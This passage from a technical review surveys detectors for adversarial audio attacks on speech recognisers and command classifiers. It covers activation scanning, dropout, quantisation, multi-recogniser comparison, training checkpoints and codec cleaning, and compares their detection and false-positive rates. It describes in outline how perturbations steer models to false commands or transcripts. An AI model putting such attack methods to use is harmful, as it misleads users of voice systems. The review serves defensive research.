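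The Lingvo layers are more relevant because their activations, like a convolutional layer's output, form a grid of time by frequency by 32 filters. Layer A had the best AUC, 0.755. With 100 clean and 100 adversarial clips, a useless detector's AUC would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.04, so layer A did better than chance, even allowing for the choice among four layers. The other three layers had AUCs close enough to 0.5 that they may have contained no usable signal.

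Masking is one possible reason for the weaker result. The attack on Lingvo puts most of its energy near loud frequencies, where the features are least responsive, so it may disturb the activations less. The smaller background of 300 clips and the network itself may also have contributed. Akinwande and colleagues tested only one attack on each system, so we can't tell from their results which of these factors mattered. Scanning Lingvo under Carlini and Wagner's attack would show whether masking was responsible.

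Nobody appears to have tried subset scanning on a command classifier. It would be easier in some ways, because every clip lasts one second and none would need truncating. The defender could also keep a separate background for each word. When an attack turns "yes" into "no", many units may be as active as they are for an ordinary "yes". Those activations are normal for speech in general, so a single background wouldn't reveal them, but they could be unusual compared with clean examples of "no". The scan could then detect traces of the original word as well as large activations.

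Memory would be a problem on a small device. Storing 28,000 four-byte activations for each of 800 clips takes about 90 megabytes, so twelve words would need more than a gigabyte. The standard patterns in the correlation check take 1.3 megabytes. Akumu and colleagues replaced the stored activations with a histogram for each unit, which cut memory use by about 30% and made computing the p-values up to four times as fast. They tested this on networks for images and molecules, and detection remained about as good.

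### Later uses

Research on subset scanning has since moved away from speech. Rateike and colleagues listed earlier applications in 2023, and only the 2020 study involved audio.

They themselves looked for signs of false statements in language models, using sets of 800 sentences about cities, 10% of them false. In one layer of the 6.7-billion-parameter model OPT, their two-directional scan found about 60% of the false sentences, and 45% of the sentences it flagged were false. A classifier trained on labelled false statements about other topics found 74%, but only 33% of the sentences it flagged were false. On BERT, an older and smaller model, at most about 11% of the sentences that either of their scans flagged were false, close to the 10% expected from random flagging.

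Several of these later studies scan many inputs together. Speakman, Cintas and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Mining*, extended the method to groups of images in a 20-layer network, and *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (2021) used group scans to find computer-generated pictures. The search alternates between finding the most abnormal units for a given group of inputs and finding the most abnormal inputs for those units, until the score stops rising. Neither step can then improve the result, but it is not necessarily the best one overall, so the researchers restart the search from several random points.

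A group scan could be useful against universal prefixes, which add the same sound to the start of many recordings. If a prefix slightly raised the same units each time, each clip might look normal on its own, but a company that receives thousands of clips could detect the repeated pattern. It would have to hold the clips until the scan was complete, so a group scan would be better suited to finding an attack in stored recordings than to stopping a command before a device carries it out.

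## What other internal signals have been used to detect adversarial audio?

The correlation check and subset scanning both run a clip through the network once and test whether the resulting activations are unusual. Other detectors slightly disturb the network or the clip and measure how much the result changes. The idea is that an attack depends on a precise combination of activations, so a small disturbance can break it. Ordinary speech, such as a clearly spoken "yes", gives the network many cues, so losing a few seldom matters.

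### Following a clip through every layer

*Fast and Accurate Detection of Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes the method most similar to the correlation check. It also protects a keyword spotter, but it looks for an unusual state in every layer instead of one. For each layer, a CNN trained by metric learning compresses the activations into a space with few dimensions, where similar inputs are close together and dissimilar ones are far apart. The detector extracts distances from each space and passes them to an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time. The LSTM then classifies the clip as clean or adversarial.

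This could reveal a change that no single layer shows. An altered "yes" might lie close to other recordings of "yes" in the first layer and close to "no" in the last, and each position would look normal on its own. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Features Distance Spaces* applies the same reasoning to images and also feeds distances to an LSTM. Yun and colleagues found that one jump between layers accounts for most of a perturbation's growth, which gives some reason to expect such a signal. But Google's command classifier has only two convolutional layers, so its sequence of distances would be very short.

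The abstract of the keyword-spotting paper describes the results as promising but gives no detection rate. The LSTM presumably also needs adversarial examples for training, while the correlation check needs them only to choose its threshold.

### Rounding the activations

Liu and Ditzler (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Audio via Activation Quantization Error*, disturb the network by rounding its activations. This rounding, called quantisation, is normally used to make networks smaller and faster. The method caps each activation at a maximum, then rounds it to the nearest of 2^k evenly spaced levels, where k is the number of bits. With a maximum of 6 and two bits, the levels are 0, 2, 4 and 6, so 2.9 becomes 2, 3.1 becomes 4 and 9 becomes 6.

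The detector transcribes each clip twice, once with rounding and once at full precision. It then computes the character error rate (CER) of the rounded transcript, using the full-precision transcript as the reference. CER works like the word error rate but counts characters. If the full-precision network outputs "open the door" and the rounded one outputs "open a door", the rounded transcript has one substitution and two deletions, so the CER is 3/13, or 0.23. The detector flags the clip if the CER reaches a threshold.

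Liu and Ditzler tested this on DeepSpeech. They rounded the fully connected layers and the recurrent layer separately, using one to nine bits for each, which gives 81 combinations. For each combination, they set the threshold halfway between the highest CER of any clean training clip and the lowest CER of any adversarial one. They then kept the combination that was most accurate on separate validation clips.

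The dataset contained 100 Common Voice clips, averaging four seconds, and a version of each clip altered by each of three attacks. The attacks were Carlini and Wagner's, Yakura and Sakuma's over-the-air attack, and a black-box attack by Taori and colleagues that combines a genetic algorithm with estimated gradients. Across all tests, accuracy ranged from 91% to 97% and AUC from 0.95 to 0.998. The table shows the results with half of the clips used for training and validation.

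| Attack | Detection rate | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 95% | 94% | 0.978 |
| Yakura and Sakuma | 95% | 96% | 0.993 |
| Taori and colleagues | 97% | 96% | 0.993 |

Since there were equal numbers of clean and adversarial clips, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 6% for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 4% to 5% for the other two. With only five clips for training and five for validation, the detector's AUC was still at least 0.95, compared with 0.936 for temporal dependency on the same recordings.

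However, the detector was always tested on the same attack that produced its training clips, so the experiment doesn't show how well a threshold chosen for one attack works on another. The short target sentences may also have made detection easier. The CER divides by the length of the full-precision transcript, which for a successful attack is the target. Every clip of up to 2.5 seconds had the target "hello google" (12 characters). If rounding breaks the attack and a 36-character original sentence reappears, the two transcripts differ by at least 24 insertions and the CER is at least 2. With a target as long as the original, the CER would probably stay below 1, closer to the values for clean speech.

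The method compares only the transcripts that the activations produce, not the activations themselves. A detector of this kind for a command classifier would have to compare the twelve scores before and after rounding.

### Silencing random units

Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero. Developers normally use it only in training, to stop a network from relying too heavily on any one unit. Jayashankar, Le Roux and Moulin (2020), in *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty*, left it on while DeepSpeech transcribed the same clip 50 times, with different units set to zero each time.

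Researchers had already used this technique on image classifiers, where each run gives a list of class probabilities and a detector can measure how far the lists scatter around their average. Transcripts can't be averaged, so Jayashankar and colleagues used the medoid, the transcript with the smallest average distance to all the others, and counted the character edits between it and each of the 50 transcripts.

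Suppose four runs give "open the door" twice, "open a door" once and "open the floor" once. The medoid is "open the door", and the distances from it are 0, 0, 3 and 2. Clean clips should produce mostly small distances, and adversarial clips should produce a wider spread. The best version of the detector summarized the distances by their first four moments, which capture their average, spread and shape, and gave these to a support vector machine, a standard classifier.

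Jayashankar and colleagues used 500 Common Voice clips, 70% of them for training, and a single target sentence, "okay google unlock phone and delete files". They trained the detector on perturbations optimised to work with dropout switched on, which they expected to be the hardest to detect, and then tested it on other attacks. They trained a separate version of the detector for recordings of everyday noises, such as construction work and car horns.

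| Adversarial clips | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 96.5% | 0.92 |
| Optimised to survive dropout | 88.5% | 0.95 |
| Optimised to survive noise reduction | 88.5% | 0.93 |
| Masked attack by Qin and colleagues | 92.0% | 0.95 |
| Hidden in everyday noises | 93.9% | 0.94 |

These results come from silencing 10% of the units in each run. At 5%, the rate used in training DeepSpeech, accuracy against Carlini and Wagner's attack was only 77%. At 4% or less, clean and adversarial clips looked much the same. The disturbance has to be strong enough to disrupt the attack but not so strong that it also disrupts the transcription of ordinary speech, and a developer would have to find that range for each network.

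Some of the reported numbers don't fit together. A simpler version of the detector, which puts one threshold on the spread of the distances, also had an accuracy of 96.5% against Carlini and Wagner's attack, but its AUC was 0.82. If a test has equal numbers of clean and adversarial clips, 96.5% accuracy means the detection rate and the share of clean clips passed add up to 1.93. Their product is then at least 0.93, and the AUC can't be lower than that product. So either the test sets were unbalanced or the accuracies and AUCs came from different tests. The results still suggest that dropout separates clean from adversarial clips, but the exact figures are uncertain.

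Fifty runs, one after another, would also be too slow for a spoken command. Google's command classifier took 146 milliseconds per clip on a Raspberry Pi, so fifty runs would take about seven seconds on that device.

### When extra runs add nothing

Disagreement between dropout runs worked much less well in another study from the same year. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) attacked a recogniser for strings of spoken digits. Its small network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, gives probabilities for 95 short speech states, and a separate search assembles the states into digits.

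They built this network in four versions: an ordinary one, an ensemble of five separately trained networks, one with dropout left on, and a Bayesian one, which draws its weights from a probability distribution. The last three give several predictions for each clip, and the researchers measured how much these disagreed. Their measures were the variance of the probabilities, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between successive predictions, and the mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate ones.

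They compared these measures with the entropy of the output itself:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability of class c. If three classes have probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, H is 0.11. If they have 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, H is 0.94. The score for a recording is the highest entropy at any time step, so a single moment of doubt is enough to raise it. To set the detector, Däubener and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the scores of 1,000 clean recordings and treated improbable scores as signs of an attack. This requires no adversarial examples.

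The table gives the AUC for 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial recordings made with projected gradient descent.

| Network | Entropy | Variance | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.989 | – | – | – |
| Ensemble | 0.990 | 0.455 | 0.892 | 0.993 |
| Dropout | 0.978 | 0.637 | 0.443 | 0.498 |
| Bayesian | 0.988 | 0.667 | 0.777 | 0.794 |

Entropy did slightly better when the perturbations were less than half as large, with AUCs between 0.991 and 0.998. Results for the other measures varied widely. For example, the AUC for the dropout network's variance rose to 0.937, while the AUC for its mutual information fell to 0.411.

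It isn't clear why dropout worked on DeepSpeech and mostly failed here. This could be partly because the digit attack used gradients from the dropout network, so the perturbations already had to work with some units missing. But Jayashankar and colleagues also tested perturbations optimised through dropout, and still got an AUC of 0.83 when they measured scatter in the output probabilities, a method close to that of Däubener and colleagues. The studies also differ in network, task and dropout settings, any of which could matter.

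This result is useful to a defender because it required only one run of an ordinary network. *DistriBlock* (2023) applies a similar idea to larger systems, using several characteristics of the output probabilities. A more complicated detector that uses hidden layers should therefore have to outperform output entropy, which takes almost no computation. Xu and colleagues didn't report that comparison for their command classifier. The Carlini-Wagner attack would be the most interesting one to test, because it may leave the top two scores nearly equal and the entropy high.

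### Adding noise to the clip

In *NCCR*, Pu, Song and Wang (2025) use a detector that leaves the network unchanged. It records the outputs of selected units, adds a little random noise to the input, and records the same units again. They call the change between the two recordings the neuron coverage change rate. This rate measures how far the outputs move, while neuron coverage, an older measure, is the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold.

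Pu and colleagues first summarized the change as a single distance. On CIFAR-10, this distance was generally larger for adversarial images than for clean ones, but the two groups overlapped. The team therefore trained a small classifier, with 1,792 parameters, on the changes at individual units for clean and adversarial examples.

On images, a classifier trained on a mixture of three attacks had an AUC of at least 0.97 against every attack except JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. Its AUC against JSMA ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. Pu and colleagues suggest that random noise spread over the whole image is a poor test for such concentrated changes. If the same holds for sound, the method may be less sensitive to a short burst than to a perturbation that covers the whole clip.

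The audio experiment used speaker recognition, which identifies who is speaking, not the words. Pu and colleagues took recordings of 251 people from LibriSpeech and tested 2,887 of them. One of their two networks, AudioNet, was a one-dimensional CNN, meaning its filters slide along a single axis. The other, xVector-PLDA, summarises a voice as a list of numbers and compares it with stored voices.

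The AUC was between 0.943 and 0.997 for four attacks: FGSM, projected gradient descent, Carlini-Wagner and FAKEBOB, a black-box attack on speaker recognition. The detector was trained on only one attack at a time, either FGSM or projected gradient descent, and its AUC against the attacks left out of its training was still 0.95 to 0.98. This is better evidence of generality than Liu and Ditzler's experiment. One of two rival detectors did slightly better against FAKEBOB, with AUCs of 0.98 and 0.99, but its AUCs on the other three attacks were only 0.69 to 0.86.

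The paper doesn't identify which results belong to AudioNet, so there is no separate figure for the CNN. Its closing to-do list still includes a discussion of how the two networks differ. Speaker recognition also tolerates noise better than command recognition in one respect, because a person's voice is present throughout a recording, whereas a command can depend on one consonant. "No" and "go" differ mainly in their first few hundredths of a second, and noise that leaves a speaker's identity intact could hide that difference. The result makes a test on command classifiers worthwhile but isn't enough to predict its outcome.

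Pu and colleagues attribute the instability to adversarial examples usually lying near a boundary between classes, where a small change to the input can change the label. That explanation doesn't fit the adversarial images in *The Odds are Odd*, which were sensitive to noise even though they were farther from a boundary, on average, than clean images. Projected gradient descent also keeps increasing the error after the label has changed, so its examples should often end up well past the boundary, yet the detector caught them about as reliably as Carlini-Wagner examples. The instability may arise because the perturbation is precisely tuned, and random noise disrupts that tuning wherever the example lies.

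### Signals inside Whisper

All of these speech systems are older or smaller than the transformers that now transcribe most speech. Two 2026 studies examined the internal states of Whisper for signs of hallucinations, which are fluent transcripts with no basis in the sound, but neither study tested adversarial audio.

Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, used 3,611 transcripts from Whisper large-v3, 858 of which human annotators had marked as containing hallucinations. They fed the sequence of decoder states to a bidirectional LSTM. On the test recordings, this detector had an AUC of 0.85 and caught 67% of hallucinations with a precision of 58%. Together with its accuracy of 88%, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 9% of the other transcripts. A classifier based on Whisper's own confidence measures had an F1 score of 0.24, compared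 with 0.62 for the LSTM.

The researchers also compared two ways of summarising the decoder states over time. Averages separated hallucinations better than maximum values did, so they concluded that hallucinations appear as "systemic shifts" and not as isolated spikes. If attacks behave the same way, a detector that looks for a few extreme activations would miss much of the signal. The middle layers of the 32-layer decoder worked best, with a linear classifier reaching an AUC of 0.82 at layer 15. The first few and last few layers were clearly worse.

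In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) instead used activations from the encoder, which turns sound into the decoder's input. They ran Whisper on recordings without speech, such as street noise, and trained linear classifiers to predict when it would treat them as speech. They tried both the raw activations and the output of a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the activations as a much larger set of features with only 50 active at a time. On nearly 27,000 test clips, the average AUC across layers was between 0.74 and 0.80. The deepest encoder layers worked best, unlike in the decoder.

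The labels make this result harder to interpret. Aparin and colleagues counted a clip as a hallucination if it passed Whisper's own filters, which use the model's estimate of whether speech was present and its confidence in the text. No person checked the transcripts. The classifiers therefore learned to predict Whisper's later outputs from its earlier activations.

The same study also changed the features, much as Xu and colleagues suppressed six activations to repair a command. Shifting ten features in each of two encoder layers cut the rate at which Whisper large-v3 treated non-speech as speech from 87% to 27%. But it also made transcription of ordinary speech less accurate. The word error rate on clean English audiobooks rose from 2.1% to 3.7%. The character error rate on one set of Chinese recordings rose from 9% to 60%, probably in part because the autoencoder had not been trained on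 Chinese speech.

An attack may also leave different traces from a hallucination. When Whisper hallucinates over street noise, the text has little basis in the audio. A targeted attack changes the encoder's output to match the false text, so the decoder might process it much like ordinary speech. A prefix that ends the transcript immediately would leave almost no decoder sequence to examine. For both attacks, the encoder's activations seem more useful to examine than the decoder's. A first test could compare them for clean recordings, the same recordings with harmless noise, and adversarial versions of equal loudness.

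## How well do detectors that do not read activations work?

Many detectors of adversarial audio use only the input sound and the recogniser's output text or label, so a defender can use them even when the recogniser runs on another company's server. Several have higher reported detection rates than the activation checks, though mostly on transcription systems, where they can use a whole sentence.

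### Comparing part of a clip with the whole

*Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposes the temporal dependency detector, which transcribes the first half of a clip, then the whole clip, and compares the first transcript with the same length of text from the start of the second. Ordinary speech should give nearly the same words both times. A perturbation optimised over the whole clip may produce the target sentence only when the recogniser processes the whole clip.

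DeepSpeech transcribed one clean clip as "then good bye said the rats and they went home" and its first half as "then good bye said the raps", which differs from the start of the full transcript in one word out of six. It transcribed an adversarial clip as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment" and its first half as "he goes cancer", which matches none of the first three words of the full transcript.

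With word error rate, this gave the AUCs of 0.93 to 0.94 mentioned earlier. Transcribing the first four fifths of the clip and counting character errors raised the best AUC to 0.969. A small recurrent network that the team trained on clean and adversarial clips reached an AUC of only 0.712 on Common Voice and 0.645 on LibriSpeech.

Xu and colleagues measured 88–91% for the method on one-second commands, but Yang and colleagues, who designed it, had chosen not to test it on such commands.

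### Comparing several recognisers

Attacks on one speech model often fail on another. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2018) uses this to detect them. Its detector transcribes each clip with the protected recogniser and at least one other, converts the transcripts to a phonetic spelling so that similar-sounding words count as similar, and flags the clip if the transcripts differ too much.

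The protected system was DeepSpeech 0.1.0. In one example, an attack made it output "a sight for sore eyes", while Google's and Amazon's recognisers returned the original phrase, "I wish you wouldn't". Even DeepSpeech 0.1.1, which has the same architecture, returned "I wish you live".

Zeng and colleagues tested 2,400 clean clips and 2,400 adversarial ones. With all three extra recognisers and a trained classifier to weigh the similarities, the system reached 99.88% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 0.04%. With one extra recogniser and a threshold set on clean speech alone, it caught at least 99.83% of attacks and wrongly flagged just under 5% of clean clips. These detection rates are higher than any the activation studies report.

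The method depends on recognisers agreeing about clean speech, and the clean clips all came from LibriSpeech, whose audiobook readings are fairly easy to transcribe. With Kaldi as the only extra recogniser, accuracy fell below 80% because Kaldi made too many mistakes on clean audio. Cheng, Sankar and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Command Detection Using Parallel Speech Recognition Systems*, wanted a second recogniser simple enough for a home device. They could detect all 20 of their adversarial commands by pairing Kaldi with the simpler Pocketsphinx, but their main claim is that a system tuned to leave normal use unaffected can detect 50%.

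Disagreement on clean clips would be a bigger problem for command classifiers as inaccurate as Google's. If two classifiers each label 87.8% of clean clips correctly and make independent mistakes, both are right on only 77% and they disagree on nearly all the rest, so the false-positive rate would be almost 23%. Real classifiers tend to mislabel the same unclear recordings, which would lower the rate, but it would probably still be too high. The same calculation gives about 4% for two modern classifiers with 98% accuracy.

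### Changing the clip and running it again

Two studies offer the fairest comparison for the activation check. Both tested a command CNN trained on Warden's dataset against Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack. *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita, 2018) tests detectors that alter each clip slightly, classify it again and flag it if the predicted word changes. The best single alteration was compression with Speex, a format designed for internet calls, which caught 88.5% of adversarial clips. Its precision was 93.7% on equal numbers of clean and adversarial clips, which implies a false-positive rate of 6%.

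A combined detector applied six alterations to each clip and flagged it if at least two of them changed the predicted word. This is the detector mentioned earlier, with 91.2% recall and 93.5% precision. Its test set was balanced, which confirms a false-positive rate of about 6%. The recall may be an underestimate, because the researchers seem to have counted every clip the attack generated, including any that failed to fool the classifier. Comparing the classifier's output scores before and after each alteration, instead of just the predicted word, caught 92.4% of attacks but flagged about 28% of clean clips.

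*Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (Rajaratnam and Kalita, 2018) describes a detector that adds random noise to a clip in growing steps and records the level at which the predicted word changes. This level should be lower for adversarial clips than for clean ones. The detector measures it with unfiltered noise and with noise in each of four frequency bands, and a trained classifier combines the five scores.

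This detector caught 93.5% of 856 successful adversarial clips with a precision of 91.8%, which implies it flagged about 8% of the 900 clean ones. Unfiltered noise alone did nearly as well, catching 93.1% and flagging about 10% of clean clips. But the method is slow, because a clip whose label flips at the eighth step needs eight extra runs, and the full detector repeats the search five times.

Both detectors come close to the activation check's 92% against the same attack, and unlike it, they have known false-positive rates.

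Rounding the audio is even simpler and may be enough against this attack. When Yang and colleagues rounded every sound sample to the nearest multiple of 256, the attack's success rate on a command CNN fell from 84% to 2.1%. Accuracy on clean clips only fell from 89.2% to 89.0%. A detector that flagged any clip whose label changed after rounding would have caught at least 97% of the successful attacks, and would have needed only one extra run of the classifier per clip. However, the perturbations in this test were smaller than the rounding step, so rounding could remove most of them. The researchers also didn't report how many clean clips changed label.

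Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, applied the same idea to transcription. Their detector transcribes a clip before and after an alteration and flags it if the character error rate between the two transcripts is too high. They tried rounding, filtering and resampling, and two methods that rebuild the sound from a compact description of speech. One of these reduces the clip to a mel spectrogram, which discards the exact timing of the waves within each frequency band, and then estimates a new waveform from it. The other, linear predictive coding, describes each sample as a weighted sum of the p samples before it plus a remainder:

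x(n) = Σₖ aₖ x(n − k) + e(n), with k from 1 to p.

The weights aₖ capture the shape of the speaker's vocal tract. The detector keeps them, replaces the remainder e with random noise and regenerates the sound. Either process is likely to remove the fine details of a perturbation.

On 100 Common Voice clips, all five alterations had an AUC of at least 0.99 against Carlini and Wagner's attack and the masked attack by Qin and colleagues. Against Qin's version for simulated rooms, the AUC for rounding fell to 0.93, while the others stayed at 1.00. The hardest attack to detect was a universal perturbation, a single sound that spoils the transcript of any recording it is added to, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.97. Hussain and colleagues explain that it garbles the original words instead of replacing them with a very different sentence, so undoing it changes the transcript less.

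### Training a classifier on attacks

A defender can also train a separate network to recognise adversarial audio directly. *Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition* used a CNN with three convolutional layers, whose filters each covered two MFCC coefficients by two frames. The researchers built one dataset with Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech and another with the genetic attack on a command classifier. Each had equal numbers of clean and adversarial clips, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

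| Trained on | Tested on Carlini-Wagner | Tested on genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.3% | 82.1% |
| Genetic attack | 48.8% | 98.4% |
| Both | 95.5% | 96.4% |

The detector trained on the genetic attack did not work against the other attack. This may be partly because the recordings differ. The first dataset has Common Voice sentences of up to seven seconds, while the second has one-second commands, so a detector trained on the short clips had never been trained on sentences, even clean ones. Within the first dataset, accuracy stayed above 99% when only the length of the target sentence changed between training and testing.

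On the command clips, detection was less accurate when the original word and the target shared sounds. These pairs may also be hard for the activation check.

### Comparing checkpoints from training

Developers usually keep only the final version of a model. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Trajectory*, also save a copy, or checkpoint, after each pass through the training data. Their detector, TRAIT, runs an input through all the checkpoints and measures how far each one's output is from the final model's:

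Lₖ(x) = loss(fₖ(x), f_K(x)),

where fₖ is the k-th checkpoint and f_K the final model. If the final model is almost certain that a clip says "no", a checkpoint that gives "no" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. The result is a curve over the course of training. TRAIT compresses the curve with a recurrent network, applies a Fourier transform and checks whether the result falls inside the region that clean examples occupy. It learns this region from clean examples alone, with a false-positive rate that the defender chooses in advance.

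For audio, Gao and colleagues trained AudioNet, a CNN, to recognise spoken digits, saving 50 checkpoints. They tested six untargeted white-box attacks, including FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner. TRAIT detected more than 97% of each, even with the false-positive rate set to 0.5%. This is the strongest result on a small speech CNN among the detectors that need no attack examples. On DeepSpeech 2, with the false-positive rate set to 1%, TRAIT detected 95.7% of clips from SMACK, an attack that changes the rhythm and intonation of speech. This is slightly below the 97% claimed in the abstract for all scenarios.

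In ordinary use, TRAIT's false-positive rate may be higher than the chosen 0.5%, because Gao and colleagues fitted the detector only to clean examples that the model had classified correctly. AudioNet misclassifies 4.6% of its test clips. If TRAIT flagged most of those, the overall rate would be closer to 5% than to 0.5%.

TRAIT would need a lot of storage and time on a small device. Google's command classifier has about half a million weights, or 2 megabytes, so 50 checkpoints would take up 100 megabytes. Running them one after another would take about seven seconds per clip on a Raspberry Pi. Gao and colleagues estimate 28.5% extra delay, but they assume that all the checkpoints run in parallel. On images, the first ten checkpoints were enough to detect about 95% of attacks at a setting of 1%, and using only ten here would cut both storage and time by about four fifths. The defender must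 also have the checkpoints, and someone who downloads a finished model would have to train it again to get them.

### Cleaning the sound with a neural codec

A neural audio codec compresses sound into a short list of codes and rebuilds it with a neural network. It picks the closest entry in one codebook, then the entry in a second codebook closest to the remainder, and so on. Suppose a value is 7.3, the first codebook contains 0, 4 and 8, and the second contains −1, 0 and 1. The codec picks 8 and then −1, and rebuilds the value as 7. If an attacker shifts the value to 7.2, the codec picks the same entries and still rebuilds it as 7, which removes the attacker's change.

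Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, passed every clip through a codec before transcription, without trying to detect adversarial audio. The table gives word error rates on LibriSpeech. The attack was untargeted and did not account for the codec.

| Input | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no codec | 5.3% | 3.9% |
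| Attacked, no codec | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| Attacked, neural codecs | 8.9–11.1% | 5.2–6.3% |
| Attacked, MP3 or Opus | 19.2–19.6% | 16.7–17.5% |

The neural codecs removed most of the damage. Heavy compression can do more harm than the attack, as MP3 and Opus did for wav2vec 2.0. The best codec settings also lost most of their advantage when the attacker optimised the attack through the codec. A defender could also use a codec as a detector by comparing the transcripts before and after compression, as WaveGuard does.

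### What reading activations saves

| Method | Extra runs of a recogniser | Attack examples | Access to the model | Effect on clean audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation check (Xu and colleagues) | none | for the threshold | activations | false-positive rate unpublished |
| Temporal dependency | one, on part of the clip | none | output only | no single rate given |
| Several recognisers | one to three, on other models | optional | output only | 0.04% to 5% flagged |
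| Six alterations with voting | six | for the threshold | output only | about 6% flagged |
| Noise flooding | often dozens | needed | output only | about 8% flagged |
| WaveGuard | one | to choose settings | output only | close to 0% flagged at best |
| Trained CNN | none, but a separate network | needed | none | at most about 3% flagged, for known attacks |
| TRAIT | one per checkpoint | none | saved checkpoints | 0.5% to 5% flagged, by choice |
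| Neural codec | none, but a codec | none | none | alters every clip |

The activation check's clearest advantage is that it needs no run beyond the classifier's own. But a detector that needs a second run could make it only when the classifier predicts a command that the device would act on. This would delay that command slightly and add almost nothing to the average workload. The output entropy that Däubener and colleagues tested also needs just one run, and it doesn't require access to hidden layers.

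The activation check needs no attack examples if the defender sets its threshold on clean speech. This is an advantage over the trained CNN and noise flooding, but temporal dependency, the comparison of several recognisers and TRAIT can also work without attack examples.

There is no evidence that detectors that read activations detect adversarial audio better than those that don't. Xu and colleagues didn't compare their detection rates with those of noise flooding or Speex compression, although researchers had already tested both as detectors on a command classifier.

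## What do the reported detection rates show?

The results below come from detectors that read or disturb the activations of a network for speech or speaker recognition.

| Study | Year | Model | Convolutional | Task | Attacks | Result | Test clips | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2019 | command classifier | yes | single words | FGSM, BIM, Carlini-Wagner, genetic | detection rate 92–95% | not given | not given |
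| Akinwande and colleagues | 2020 | DeepSpeech | no | transcription | Carlini-Wagner | AUC 0.038–0.982, by layer | 200 clean, 90 adversarial | not given |
| Akinwande and colleagues | 2020 | Lingvo | partly | transcription | masked | AUC 0.479–0.755, by layer | 100 clean, 100 adversarial | not given |
| Liu and Ditzler | 2020 | DeepSpeech | no | transcription | Carlini-Wagner, over-the-air, black-box | accuracy 91–97%, AUC 0.95–0.998 | 100 clean and 100 adversarial per attack, including training clips | roughly 3–10%, from precision and recall |
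| Jayashankar and colleagues | 2020 | DeepSpeech | no | transcription | Carlini-Wagner and four variants | accuracy 88.5–96.5%, AUC 0.92–0.95 | 30% of 500 | not given |
| Pu and colleagues | 2025 | AudioNet, xVector-PLDA | AudioNet only | speaker recognition | FGSM, projected gradient descent, Carlini-Wagner, FAKEBOB | AUC 0.943–0.997 | 2,887 | not given |

Only the first row concerns a CNN that recognises commands, and it is based on one experiment that Xu and colleagues described in two papers. *DLA* reports another kind of measure, an F1 score of 0.82 on DeepSpeech. These numbers can't be ranked, partly because the models and attacks differ.

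### Detection rate, accuracy and AUC

Xu and colleagues' detection rate of 92–95% is the share of adversarial clips that were detected. Readers can't judge it without the false-positive rate, which is the share of normal clips wrongly flagged, because lowering the detection threshold can raise both.

Accuracy is the share of correct decisions across clean and adversarial clips together, so it depends on the proportion of each. A detector that never flags anything is 50% accurate on a balanced test and 99.99% accurate when one clip in 10,000 is adversarial.

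The AUC avoids both problems but averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. Suppose detector A scores 90% of adversarial clips above every clean clip, and its scores for the other 10% are distributed like those for clean clips. Detector B scores 90% of clean clips below every adversarial clip, and its scores for the other 10% are distributed like those for adversarial clips. Both have an AUC of 0.95, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, A detects about 90% of attacks and B detects 10%.

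The gap between AUC and detection rate can also be large in real tests. The simplest detector in *DistriBlock* takes the median of the probabilities that a transcription system gives its possible outputs at each time step, averages these medians over the recording and flags recordings with improbable averages. Across seven models, its mean AUC against Carlini and Wagner's attack was 0.99 with clean recordings and 0.97 with noisy ones. With thresholds meant to flag at most 1% of unaltered clips, its accuracy against this attack and a masked one averaged 91.6% on tests with equal numbers of altered and unaltered clips. That implies a detection rate of about 84% on average, but the rate was only 72% for one Mandarin model.

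### Most alarms would be false

Even a detector with good test results can raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are presumably rare. If a share r of all commands is adversarial, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f).

If 100 of a million commands are adversarial, a detector with a 94% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate catches 94 attacks and raises 49,995 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 500 is real. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it raises 9,999 false alarms, and about one alarm in 107 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one clean command in 10,600.

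In this example, improving the detection rate from 94% to 100% would catch six more attacks, while cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would prevent about 40,000 false alarms. The rate of 100 attacks per million is assumed, and on a device under sustained attack, a much larger share of alarms would be real. But the number of false alarms hardly depends on this assumption. A household that gives 20 commands a day would get about one false alarm a day at 5% and one every five days at 1%.

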